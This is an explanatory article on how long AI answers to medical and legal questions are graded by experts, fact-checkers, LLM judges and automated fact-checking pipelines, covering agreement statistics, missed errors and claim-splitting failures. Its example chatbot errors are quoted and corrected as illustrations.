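# Combining human annotation and automated fact-checking to grade long medical and legal answers

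## What is graded in a long professional answer, and by whom?

AI systems now answer medical and legal questions in several paragraphs of prose. To measure how reliable these systems are, someone has to grade their answers. There is no answer key, as there is for a multiple-choice exam. An answer may contain a dozen statements, most of them true, and the grader has to find the false ones. Doctors and lawyers do this work, as do people with less training who look things up, and software increasingly does part of it. All of these graders make mistakes, which affect the published scores.

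Suppose a parent writes that a one-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks what to do. A chatbot replies:

> Most fevers in babies come from a virus, and a temperature of 38°C (100.4°F) or more counts as a fever. Antibiotics shorten most viral infections. Dress the baby in light clothing and keep the room comfortable. Offer sips of salty broth to replace lost fluid.

The sentence about antibiotics is false, and it follows a sentence that a doctor would accept. Now suppose someone asks a legal research tool whether same-sex couples in the United States have a right to marry:

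> Yes. The Fourteenth Amendment protects the right of same-sex couples to marry. *Miranda v. Arizona*, 384 U.S. 436 (1966). Every state must license these marriages and recognise those from other states.

Each statement of law here is right, but the citation is wrong. *Miranda* concerns what the police must tell a suspect before questioning, while the right to marry comes from *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). The mismatched pair comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of commercial legal research tools.

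### Units of grading

A grader can give one verdict on the whole medical answer, or a verdict on each section, sentence or claim. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false. If each piece of advice counts as a claim that the action suits the patient, the answer has six claims. Two are wrong, the one about antibiotics and, as explained below, the one about broth. The error rate therefore depends on the unit graded. It is 100% by whole answer or by section, 50% by sentence and 33% by claim.

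Published studies use all four. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), fifteen physicians marked 888 whole answers from four late-2024 chatbots as acceptable or problematic. The share marked problematic ranged from 21.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43.2% for Meta's Llama.

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had annotators judge 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, first as a whole and then section by section, where a section is a block of text between line breaks. Judging by section was meant to make annotators read carefully without forcing them to agree on what counts as one claim. An answer's overall accuracy rating correlated only loosely with its share of faulty sections (−0.39, where −1 would be a perfect match). Most answers with three or more sections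 and the top overall rating had an error in at least one section.

Sentences are a common compromise. In MedExpert, a dataset of 540 chatbot answers on mental health and prenatal care, clinicians highlighted false text. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) counts any sentence with a highlight as faulty, and also uses a program to split the same answers into claims. In *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) treated each sentence as a claim because finer units would have cost considerably more to evaluate. Their experts judged whether every word was correct, so the first sentence of the baby answer, which makes two claims, would fail if either were false.

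### Kinds of fault

A false statement is the most obvious fault, though it isn't always clear what counts as false. Cecil and Freedman also count a section as faulty if it gets certainty, risk or urgency wrong. One of their examples is the sentence that normal body temperature is "always" 98.6°F, which gives the standard figure but is wrong to say "always".

An adult with flu can drink salty broth, but it could harm a one-week-old, which is why Draelos and colleagues list it among their examples of unsafe advice. A grader who saw only the claim "salty broth replaces lost fluid" would pass it. Splitting an answer into small units makes errors easier to locate, but it also removes information about the patient unless whoever splits the answer keeps that context with each unit.

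In law the missing context is usually a date or a place. Lexis+ AI, one of the tools that Magesh and colleagues evaluated, gave the "undue burden" test as the standard for abortion restrictions, which was correct until the Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 2022. Place matters because federal appeals courts can read the same statute differently, so an accurate account of one circuit's rule may be the wrong answer for an employer in another.

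The worst fault in the baby answer is that the chatbot never tells the parent that an infant under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. Even with all six claims corrected, the answer would still be dangerous. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, point out that an omission gives the patient no sign that anything is missing. It also gives the grader no sentence to mark, so to catch it the grader needs either a sense of what belongs in the answer or a rubric, a list of criteria that experts have written for the question. DeLucia and colleagues rated 34% of the MedExpert answers as incomplete, using a threshold that ignores mild omissions.

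Citations raise the separate question of groundedness: whether the source cited for a statement supports it, as distinct from whether the statement is true. Magesh and colleagues score the two in sequence. They label a response correct, incorrect or a refusal. If it is correct, they label it again:

- *grounded*, if the key statements cite law that supports them;
- *misgrounded*, if they cite law that does not;
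- *ungrounded*, if they cite nothing.

The *Miranda* answer is correct but misgrounded. Magesh and colleagues call a response a hallucination if it is either incorrect or misgrounded. They classify an ungrounded response as incomplete because it asserts nothing false. Their definition is stricter than that of some vendors, who consider a citation sound if the case exists. The stricter definition seems right for lawyers, who would otherwise have to read every cited case to find out whether it is relevant.

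In practice, some claims are true but not fully supported by their sources. Malaviya and colleagues recruited experts to rate truth and support separately in answers from GPT-4 and other 2023 systems. In many fields, the experts judged more than 85% of claims factually correct, yet about 35% of medical claims and 31% of legal claims lacked full support from their sources.

Studies differ on which of these faults count, and the rule sometimes changes between stages of a single study. Cecil and Freedman told their first annotators that checking references was not part of the task, but told the doctors who later reviewed disputed sections that a reference to a non-existent publication could be a minor error. Part of any disagreement between two graders may therefore come from their instructions.

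### Four graders and two jobs

The *expert* is a doctor or lawyer who judges from training and experience. Cecil and Freedman hired general practitioners at $130 an hour and asked them to answer from what they already knew. In 12% of their initial judgments, the doctors said they could not decide without research. For legal answers, Magesh and colleagues used expert graders throughout and rejected letting AI tools check themselves, because the work depends on whether a source has authority.

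The *trained non-expert* looks things up. Cecil and Freedman hired fact-checkers at $30 an hour after a skills test, and required each to find a source relevant to the section. Before searching, the fact-checkers said they needed research for 35% of judgments.

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade an answer or find its errors, with or without retrieved evidence. The same study used GPT-5 as the judge, without retrieved evidence. The prompt contained the question, one section, the surrounding text and a warning that errors were fairly rare. GPT-5 returned a short reason and a verdict of true or false.

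An *automated fact-checker* is a program that splits an answer into claims, retrieves evidence for each and gives a verdict. One example is MedScore, which *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* uses to split answers into claims.

These graders can do two jobs. A first-pass annotator reads an unmarked answer and marks its errors. An adjudicator decides whether errors flagged by other people or by software are real. The jobs call for different skills, because only the annotator has to notice the antibiotics sentence unprompted. In the study by Cecil and Freedman, medical professionals, medical trainees and AI researchers did the first pass, GPT-5 added flags, and the doctors and fact-checkers adjudicated 834 sections. The earlier verdicts conflicted on nearly all of these sections.

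### From verdicts to a score

The organisers of a benchmark then settle on one verdict per item. They may keep only the items on which all annotators agree, take the majority verdict, or let an adjudicator overrule the annotators. The final verdicts are called reference labels, and they count as correct in the benchmark.

Some benchmarks use those labels to score the model that wrote the answers. Draelos and colleagues do this, as do Magesh and colleagues, who report that the legal products they tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Other benchmarks score an error detector, a person or program that looks for errors in existing text. *MedFact* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese medical writing, contains 1,058 correct texts and 1,058 with a single factual error, and a model must tell them apart.

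An invented example shows how the scoring of a detector works. Reference labels cover 1,000 claims, of which 50 are errors.

| | Labelled an error | Labelled correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the claim | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Detector leaves it unflagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are real errors (40/60, or 67%). *Recall* is the share of real errors that the detector finds (40/50, or 80%). *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 73% here and falls sharply if either is low. *Specificity* is the share of correct claims left unflagged (930/950, or 98%). *Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, is a poor guide because a detector that flagged nothing would score 95%, close to this detector's 97%.

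Precision also depends on how common errors are. If half of the 1,000 claims were errors, the same proportion as in *MedFact*, a detector with the same recall and specificity would have a precision of about 97%. A detector that does well on a balanced test may therefore raise many false alarms on ordinary answers.

Errors that annotators miss make the answering model look better and a good detector look unreliable. Suppose that 15 of the detector's 20 apparent false alarms were real errors that the annotators had overlooked. The model's true error rate is then 6.5%, slightly above the benchmark's figure of 5%. The detector's true precision is 55/60, or 92%, far above the benchmark's figure of 67%.

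Something similar happened with the GPT-5 judge of Cecil and Freedman. When the reference labels came only from sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed, there were six errors in 1,339 sections, and the judge's precision was 2%. After doctors adjudicated the disputed sections, the same verdicts had a precision of 90%. The 90% is somewhat inflated because the sections the doctors reviewed were chosen partly using the judge's own flags. Fresh GPT-5 runs, whose new flags nobody reviewed, had a median precision of 82%.

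### Agreement when errors are rare

Organisers usually defend their reference labels by reporting how often annotators agree. Raw agreement misleads when errors are rare, since two people who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything, whether or not they read it. Chance-corrected agreement measures how much more often graders agree than chance would produce. For two graders the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

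κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected if each grader kept the same share of flags but placed them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of graders.

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) works through cases of 100 items each. The first two rows below come from that paper, with "flag" standing for one of its two categories. The third row is an invented case with even fewer errors.

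| Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 15 | 80 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 15 | 84 | 85% | 84% | 0.04 |

In the last row, one annotator flags nine claims and the other flags eight. By chance, they would both flag a claim 0.7% of the time (0.09 × 0.08) and both pass it 83.7% of the time (0.91 × 0.92), so they would agree 84.4% of the time. Their actual agreement of 85% is barely higher.

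Pairs of Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators agreed on 85% of section verdicts, but their alpha was only 0.15. About one verdict in ten was "error", and at that rate chance would produce about 82% agreement. Magesh and colleagues report almost the same raw agreement, 85.4%, for a second grader who relabelled 48 legal responses, but their kappa was 0.77. Their three outcomes (correct, incomplete and hallucinated) were all common, so chance would have produced less than 40% agreement. Legal grading can also combine high raw agreement with a low kappa. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, one quality rating had 78.6% exact agreement and a kappa of −0.11, because most items fell into a single rating category.

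Some statisticians see such results as a defect of kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different measure, the B-statistic, which stays close to raw agreement when one category dominates. B is less helpful for error-finding, because it can be high even when raters never agree on an error. In one of their examples, two raters agree on 90% of items but never on an item in the rare category, which in error-finding would be the errors, and B is still 0.895.

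An older remedy, which they attribute to Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to report agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately. Cecil and Freedman publish the pair counts needed to do this. Both annotators flagged the section in 313 pairs, neither did in 10,859, and only one did in 2,045. Agreement is therefore 91% on "no error" but 23% on "error", so when one annotator flagged a section, a second who had read the same text also flagged it less than a quarter of the time.

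## How many errors do qualified readers miss, and why?

In MDHJudgments, the dataset that Cecil and Freedman built from their 541 chatbot answers, a typical first-pass annotator missed about four in five errors. The eight medical experts among the twenty annotators missed more than the students and AI researchers did. Nobody knew in advance where all the errors were, so these figures depend on how the researchers searched for them.

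### How the missed errors came to light

The answers came from GPT-4.1 and two fairly small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. All three are older than GPT-5, the LLM judge. An answer had eight sections on average. Two or more annotators read most of the answers, and on 1,741 sections they all agreed that there was a claim to judge. They disagreed about whether 402 of those sections contained an error, and agreed on an error in only six. So almost every time one annotator found an error, another had read the same section and found none.

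To find out who was right, Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudicators:

- 402 on which the annotators disagreed;
- 389 that only GPT-5 flagged;
- 35 that nobody flagged, although the researchers had told the chatbot to insert an error;
- 8 that the annotators flagged and GPT-5 passed.

At least one general practitioner and one fact-checker judged each of the 834 sections. The doctors found errors in 692 and the fact-checkers in 596. Individual first-pass annotators missed most errors, with a recall of 21% against the doctors' verdicts and 20% against the fact-checkers'. What they did flag was usually wrong in the judges' view too, with a precision of 87% and 75% respectively.

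GPT-5 found 71% of the errors that the doctors confirmed and 80% of those that the fact-checkers confirmed. These figures favour GPT-5 because its own flags helped fill the pool. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which added nothing to the pool, still found 59% and 65% respectively. Neither people nor software was enough alone. In about a fifth of the pool, the doctors confirmed an error that GPT-5 had missed.

The breakdown by type of annotator, scored against the doctors' verdicts, is surprising:

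| First-pass annotators | Number | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 6 | 37% | 90% |
| Students in medical training | 6 | 22% | 89% |
| Medical experts | 8 | 12% | 80% |

Using the fact-checkers' verdicts instead barely changes each group's recall (35%, 23% and 11%). The groups read different sections, which were not randomly assigned, so the ranking could partly reflect differences between the sections. Researchers and students also had to find at least one relevant source for every answer, while the medical experts could rely on what they knew. Cecil and Freedman suggest this may explain the experts' low recall. If so, looking things up matters more in first-pass annotation than having a medical qualification.

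### Is recall really that low?

More than 900 sections with claims were never adjudicated because neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had flagged them. Any errors in those sections count as correct text, which inflates the annotators' measured recall, though probably not by much. If one in ten of the sections held an error, recall would fall from 21% to about 19%.

The doctors reached about three quarters of their final error verdicts before reading earlier reviewers' comments. A more worrying possibility is that these comments influenced the adjudicators, since a persuasive comment can be wrong. Before reading the comments, the doctors reported a major error in 35% of their judgments and a minor one in another 30%. After reading them, they reported errors in a further 20% of judgments.

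The later 20% deserve little weight, because the doctors in the survey were asked to assume that the comments were correct. If all of those verdicts were mistaken and all concerned sections the annotators had passed, recall would rise to roughly 27%.

The 35% may also partly reflect how the reviews were set up. Before their first judgment, the adjudicating doctors read that some reviewers had noticed issues with the excerpt. They could also change their first answer later, and the published percentages include only final answers. The first-pass annotators' guidelines, by contrast, told them to expect many, if not most, sections to be accurate. These different expectations alone could lead an annotator to pass a borderline section and an adjudicator to fail it.

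The adjudicators also used a wider definition of error, which included bad references. Of the sections in which doctors found an error, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had a comment about missing information. Many of these sections also had other complaints, so it is unclear how many of the errors count only under the wider definition.

Among the adjudicators, two doctors judged 114 of the sections and agreed on 81% of them, but their alpha was only 0.05. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, with an alpha of about 0.15 calculated from the counts. Doctors and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of the pool.

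The doctors' alpha is low because they reported an error in 89% of the judgments on those 114 sections. When one doctor cleared a section, the second cleared it only 15% of the time. A second opinion therefore gave almost no information about which sections were sound. Cecil and Freedman did not give the adjudicators a random sample of unflagged sections, which would have shown how often doctors report errors in text that nobody suspects. The lack of such a sample seems a more serious problem than the influence of the comments.

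In a smaller check on a second dataset, Cecil and Freedman ran the GPT-5 judge on MedExpert, a set of clinician-annotated answers on mental health and pregnancy, and sent 124 disputed sections to doctors. The judge had flagged 65 sections that MedExpert's clinicians had left unmarked, and the doctors found errors in 51 of them (78%). Some of these errors were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, but others could have done harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure. MedExpert's clinicians had been looking for potential clinical harm, so not every one of the 51 is an oversight.

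The clinicians had marked errors in the other 59 sections, and the judge had passed them. The doctors agreed with the clinicians on 32 and rejected the reported error in 27. Across the whole set, the doctors cleared a third of the sections, so they were not endorsing every flag.

The 20% figure is therefore uncertain. But recall would reach one half only if several of these objections held fully, and counting the errors that nobody noticed would lower it.

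### Errors inside correct, fluent text

In one published example, a parent asks whether a teenager's cramps and greasy stools mean that a treatment has stopped working. The chatbot lists inflammatory bowel disease among the possible causes and says that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis can impair absorption and cause greasy stools. This is true of Crohn's disease, but ulcerative colitis usually has no such effect because it affects the colon, well past the point where the gut absorbs fat. The adjudicating doctor at first found no error, but after reading GPT-5's comment, admitted the mistake and called the chatbot's error major. The error is easy to miss because the two diseases belong to the same family and are often mentioned together, so the sentence looks familiar.

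Qualified readers can miss an error that is only a single word. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), trained experts verified claims from AI answers about politics, and an AI judge built from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did the same. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. One of the claims was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Although these answers were about politics, a word like "all" can make a medical or legal claim false just as easily.

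Such errors are even easier to miss when readers judge an answer as a whole, which is why overall ratings correlate only weakly (−0.39) with faulty sections. Some answers with only one or two sections had an error in every section, and the most common overall rating for these answers was "fully accurate".

An obvious remedy is to make people read one sentence at a time. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025; first released as *LongQAEval*) tested this with six physicians and 100 real patient questions. Each question had three answers, from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes through up to six highlighted sentences. They judged whether the text was correct and relevant and whether it communicated risks. The table shows their chance-corrected agreement, with two figures for sentences because the researchers combined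 the sentence ratings in two ways.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

Reading sentence by sentence improved agreement on correctness, which a reader can often judge from the sentence itself, but reduced agreement on relevance, which depends on the question and the rest of the answer. Neither method produced good agreement on risks, probably because a reader has to think of warnings the answer should have included.

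These figures measure agreement, so they don't show that the physicians found more errors. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters guessing at random would choose each category equally often. It therefore stays high when raters rate almost everything correct, as they did here. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average correctness rating for sentences was 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians.

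The study gives better evidence about how style affects raters. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians' answers scored only 0.78 for correctness, against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When raters judged individual sentences, the physicians' disadvantage disappeared. The physicians' answers were the shortest of the three, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length and elaboration for correctness. Here that led raters to mark down sound answers, but the same habit would lead a reader to pass a long, polished answer containing a mistake.

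Doctors who use AI drafts are also influenced by polished writing. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who edited chatbot answers to patients' questions generally described them as "well-written", "complete" and "accurate", although the answers also contained errors that needed careful correction. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) looks at which drafts clinicians chose to use. An LLM pipeline counted 0.27 errors per used draft, against a comparison rate of 0.69, so clinicians seem to have avoided many of the worse drafts. The errors in the drafts they used were more often subtle failures of reasoning, such as not telling the patient when to seek urgent care. The LLM's counts may be off, but the pattern is consistent with readers catching visible errors and missing less obvious ones.

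Physicians can be good at finding subtle errors in other kinds of text, such as clinical notes. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that physicians consistently flagged inconsistencies in these notes that models often overlooked, such as a treatment recommendation that didn't fit the patient's earlier circulatory findings. OpenAI's o1-mini missed that error, while GPT-4.1 caught it when given relevant examples. The note itself contained the evidence against the recommendation, whereas someone checking a chatbot's answer to a patient usually has to remember the evidence or look it up.

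### Too little time and the wrong specialism

Annotators rarely have time to search for sources. Physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues spent about four minutes rating a whole answer, and nearly eight minutes when they rated it sentence by sentence, or roughly 77 seconds a sentence. That is long enough to compare a sentence with what they already know, but hardly long enough to find and read a guideline. The researchers also found that rating three sentences gave much the same scores as rating six, at about half the cost. Rating fewer sentences is a sensible way to estimate an average score, but it misses any errors in the sentences that are skipped.

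First-pass annotators in the Cecil and Freedman study typically used one to three references for an answer of about eight sections, so they probably didn't consult a separate source for most sections.

Malaviya and colleagues also suggest that a lack of time may explain why their experts called only just over half of the claims in AI answers "definitely correct", since it is hard to be confident about a claim quickly. Judgments that require a patient's full record take even more time. For that reason, the clinician in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical summaries, reviewed only 24 pairs of summaries. None of these studies varied the time allowed and measured the effect on recall, so the size of the effect is unknown.

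Chatbots also write about far more than a medical degree covers. *MEDEC* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of errors in clinical notes, states that finding such errors requires specialised knowledge and sometimes practical experience. It also cites a survey in which one in five patients who had read their notes reported a mistake, most often about a diagnosis. Patients can notice such mistakes without medical training because they know their own history.

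Annotators often work outside their own field. The physicians in the Bologna study worked on primary care, but their specialties included pathology, radiology and surgery. Their average confidence was about 3.4 out of 5, whether they worked answer by answer or sentence by sentence. General practitioners also adjudicated cystic fibrosis, a specialist subject. These examples don't show how much higher a specialist's recall would be. Using specialists probably wouldn't solve the problem completely, because unaided specialists reached only 60.8% accuracy in DeepFact, which a later section describes.

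### Scattered evidence and real disagreement

Even a reader with time and the right training may find that no single source settles the matter. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, tried to give five clinical experts near-ideal conditions for checking health claims from Reddit posts. For each claim, the experts received the full post, a description of the patients, treatment and outcome, and the same ten abstracts of randomised trials, retrieved by software. They judged whether each trial was relevant and whether it supported the claim, then gave an overall verdict. Over three rounds, they spent four hours in meetings discussing disagreements and refining the guidelines.

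In the last round all five experts checked the same five claims. Their agreement fell as the judgments became less mechanical:

| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the trial concern the same treatment? | 0.71 |
| Does it concern the same kind of patient? | 0.42 |
| Does it measure the same outcome? | 0.20 |
| Is it relevant overall? | 0.16 |
| Does the evidence as a whole support the claim? | 0.12 |

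When the experts gave an optional verdict from their own clinical knowledge, kappa was −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

These numbers are based on very little data. Of the 25 overall verdicts, 20 were "no relevant abstracts", including every verdict on three of the five claims. The disagreement over the final verdict therefore comes from the other two claims, on which only half of the ten verdicts were "no relevant abstracts". The study is more useful for its account of why the experts disagreed.

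Often the evidence did not exist. One Reddit user asked whether grapefruit affects two epilepsy drugs, which no trial had tested. Some trials would be unethical or impractical, and others would not be useful to doctors. Clinicians checking such a claim have to combine other kinds of evidence, and two clinicians may choose different evidence. Another user mentioned herbs that help with "regulating the cycle", which some experts took to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others took to mean skipping periods. Chatbots usually write more precisely than Reddit users, so ambiguity may be less of a problem in their answers.

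Experts also differ over how wrong a claim has to be before it counts as false. Joseph and colleagues give the example of a claim that pineapple juice is a remedy for sinus trouble. If the juice helps only a little and slowly, one expert might call the claim a minor inaccuracy and another might call it a dangerous one. The experts often gave similar reasons for different labels, and in discussion they accepted each other's explanations.

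The *NewsBench* experts also disagreed when they verified claims, with an alpha of only 0.39 despite detailed guidelines. Wilde and colleagues concluded from the experts' explanations that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether "most" was accurate.

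In MDHJudgments, some disagreements are about the facts themselves. One chatbot answer stated that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the normal calorie intake. GPT-5 objected that this was too high. A fact-checker agreed, citing a children's hospital leaflet that recommends 30–50% more calories for many teenagers with the disease. The doctor also marked the section as wrong, but because of other mistakes. On the calories, the doctor thought GPT-5 might be wrong, since many children need two to three times the usual intake. The reference label records an error but not the adjudicators' disagreement about the calories.

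In another case, the chatbot answered that lasting fatigue and dizziness are a known complication of Rocky Mountain spotted fever in teenagers. A first-pass annotator disagreed, the fact-checker found no evidence for the claim and marked an error, and the doctor found nothing wrong. Cecil and Freedman did not try to separate real disagreement from slips caused by tiredness or a wrong click, so it is unknown what share of the "missed" errors are differences of opinion.

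### What is known about lawyers

None of the legal studies discussed here measures what share of errors a lawyer misses on a first reading, so we have no legal figure to compare with the 20% from medicine.

The limited evidence on lawyers suggests that they face some of the same difficulties. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some American public defenders reported that misleading summaries of the law were harder to spot than obvious citation errors. One said that a commercial research tool, asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, might answer that the courts are split and cite a real case as allowing the defence under certain conditions. A lawyer can confirm in seconds that the case exists, but has to read it to discover that it does not support the answer.

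Fluent writing appears to mislead legal experts too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a test in which models wrote judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The judgments by Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 were so polished that at first they seemed legally valid even to the expert jury. The jury later changed its view, and every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. These experts had reason to look closely because they were grading an exam, but a busy lawyer may not.

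Two other sources show that people miss errors, but not how often. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, though some came from people without a lawyer, and nobody knows how many fabrications were caught before filing. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of law students in India. Those who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The students may have learned to check after being misled by fabricated citations, but this is a single survey and the ratings are self-reported.

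Legal annotation often relies on very few people. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), one law graduate identified 676 false references to statutes and precedents in answers by o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. With only one annotator, there is no agreement between annotators to report and no way to tell how many false references that person missed.

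## How does an automated fact-checker work, and where does it fail on medical answers?

An automated fact-checker can look up every statement in a long answer, which human annotators rarely have time to do. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, a 2026 study from Johns Hopkins University, GPT-5.4 checked 27,751 claims from 540 medical answers against a library of medical texts in about 24 hours, for about $150. But it refuted a claim in only about a quarter of the sentences that clinicians had double-checked and found to be wrong.

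### One answer, step by step

Suppose a pregnant woman asks a chatbot whether she has to give up coffee, and it replies:

> Giving up coffee can feel hard. If you are pregnant, limit caffeine to 200 mg a day. That is about two mugs of instant coffee. Tea and cola contain caffeine too. Decaffeinated coffee contains none.

The last sentence is false, because decaffeinated coffee usually contains a few milligrams a cup. The rest is standard advice.

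The program first uses a language model to split the answer into claims, with a prompt that includes worked examples. The model should leave out the opening sentence, which offers sympathy and asserts nothing that a medical text could confirm, so four claims remain.

Each claim then needs any context it lost when it was separated from its paragraph. "That is about two mugs of instant coffee" is unclear on its own, so the model rewrites it as "200 mg of caffeine is about two mugs of instant coffee". The advice about 200 mg has to keep the words "if you are pregnant". Some programs restore context while splitting the answer into claims, and others do it afterwards.

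Next, a search program called a retriever looks for evidence on each claim. It compares the claim with millions of short passages from papers and textbooks and returns the closest matches, usually five or ten. A second language model, the verifier, uses those passages to give the claim a label such as "supported", "refuted" or "no evidence". The answer's score is the share of its claims labeled "supported". If every step works, the verifier labels the claim about decaffeinated coffee "refuted" and the other three "supported", for a score of 75%.

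Now suppose the splitter drops "if you are pregnant". The claim becomes "people should limit caffeine to 200 mg a day". The retriever finds passages stating that most adults can safely have up to 400 mg, and the verifier refutes the claim. The score falls to 50%, although the chatbot's advice was right and the verifier read its passages correctly. A lost condition can also hide an error. If the chatbot had wrongly told the woman that 400 mg a day was safe in pregnancy, the passages would support the claim left after the same omission.

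*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often claims lose their context. Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE, a general-purpose fact-checker, had extracted from answers by GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. About 13% of the claims were incomplete. Of these, 51% had lost a condition and 38% contained an unclear reference, like "that" in the coffee answer. Splitting answers into claims also broke links of time or cause between statements, a little more than once per answer. A program that loses a causal link may confirm that two things happened without testing whether one caused the other.

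The questions in that study were general, and medical advice probably contains more conditions. Liu and colleagues added a repair step. Three language models look for incomplete claims, and a model then rewrites them. Together, the three models found 89% of the incomplete claims that the annotators had marked. The repaired pipeline produced 19% fewer incomplete claims than the best alternative tested.

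The later steps can fail even when the claims are sound. The retriever may return a passage on caffeine withdrawal that mentions decaffeinated coffee without giving its caffeine content. The verifier may count "very little caffeine" as support for "no caffeine". The final score gives the claim about cola the same weight as the one about the safety limit, and it does not reflect anything the chatbot left out.

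### From biographies to medical advice

FActScore, released in 2023, made this design popular. It checked biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. Biographies suit the method because most of their sentences state a plain fact about one named person, and those facts rarely depend on conditions.

SAFE followed in 2024 and used Google Search in place of Wikipedia. Its developers claimed that it outperformed crowdworkers. They compared the two on about 16,000 facts from the FActScore biographies, and the verdicts agreed on 72%. The developers then took a random 100 of the disagreements, worked out the right answers themselves and found SAFE correct on 76. The claim therefore rests on 100 disputed facts from biographies. It doesn't account for facts that SAFE and the crowdworkers both got wrong, and the comparison didn't include doctors or lawyers.

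Many sentences contain nothing to check, so VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims. It gives the splitter the surrounding text so that each claim makes sense on its own.

In *DAHL*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) applied the FActScore approach to biomedicine, using 8,573 questions generated from research papers. They used GPT-4o to split answers into claims, then compared the number of claims with a human annotator's count and found no significant difference. This is a weak test of the splitter, because the counts can match even when a claim has lost a condition. The coffee answer yields four claims whether or not the splitter keeps "if you are pregnant".

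In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) designed a splitter for medical advice. Its prompt describes common splitting errors, such as dropping a condition or leaving an instruction in wording that no source would use, and gives eight worked examples. They tested it on 300 answers that Llama 3.1 405B had rewritten from verified doctors' replies on Reddit. The model was told to explain medical terms and add some empathy without changing the doctors' recommendations.

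The table compares three splitters on these answers. The scores are the share of claims that a language model judged true when it checked them against three sources.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Valid claims in three hand-checked answers | 14 of 75 | 28 of 39 | 9 of 10 |
| Score against the doctor's original reply | 81% | 93% | 94% |
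| Score against retrieved medical texts | 45% | 63% | 65% |
| Score against GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32% | 70% | 82% |

FActScore broke the answers into fragments. For example, it extracted the claim "The tests are rare" from a sentence advising what to do *if* certain tests were rare. VeriScore produced few bad claims, but it extracted few claims overall and found nothing to check in 15% of the answers. MedScore extracted the most valid claims, although 4 of its 39 claims in the hand-checked sample were incomplete. That sample is tiny, and Huang and colleagues had developed MedScore on the same dataset, so its advantage may be smaller on other data.

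In the last three rows, the answers stay the same, but their score ranges from 32% to 94% depending on the splitter and the source of evidence. With MedScore's claims, the answers score 93% against the doctors' replies and 63% against the medical texts. Some of the doctors may have been wrong, but probably not about a third of what they wrote. Huang and colleagues read the verifier's output and found that when true claims failed, it was usually because the retriever had found no relevant passage. They also found that overly general claims matched many passages and passed easily. They advise against relying on any single score.

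### Testing the pipeline against clinicians

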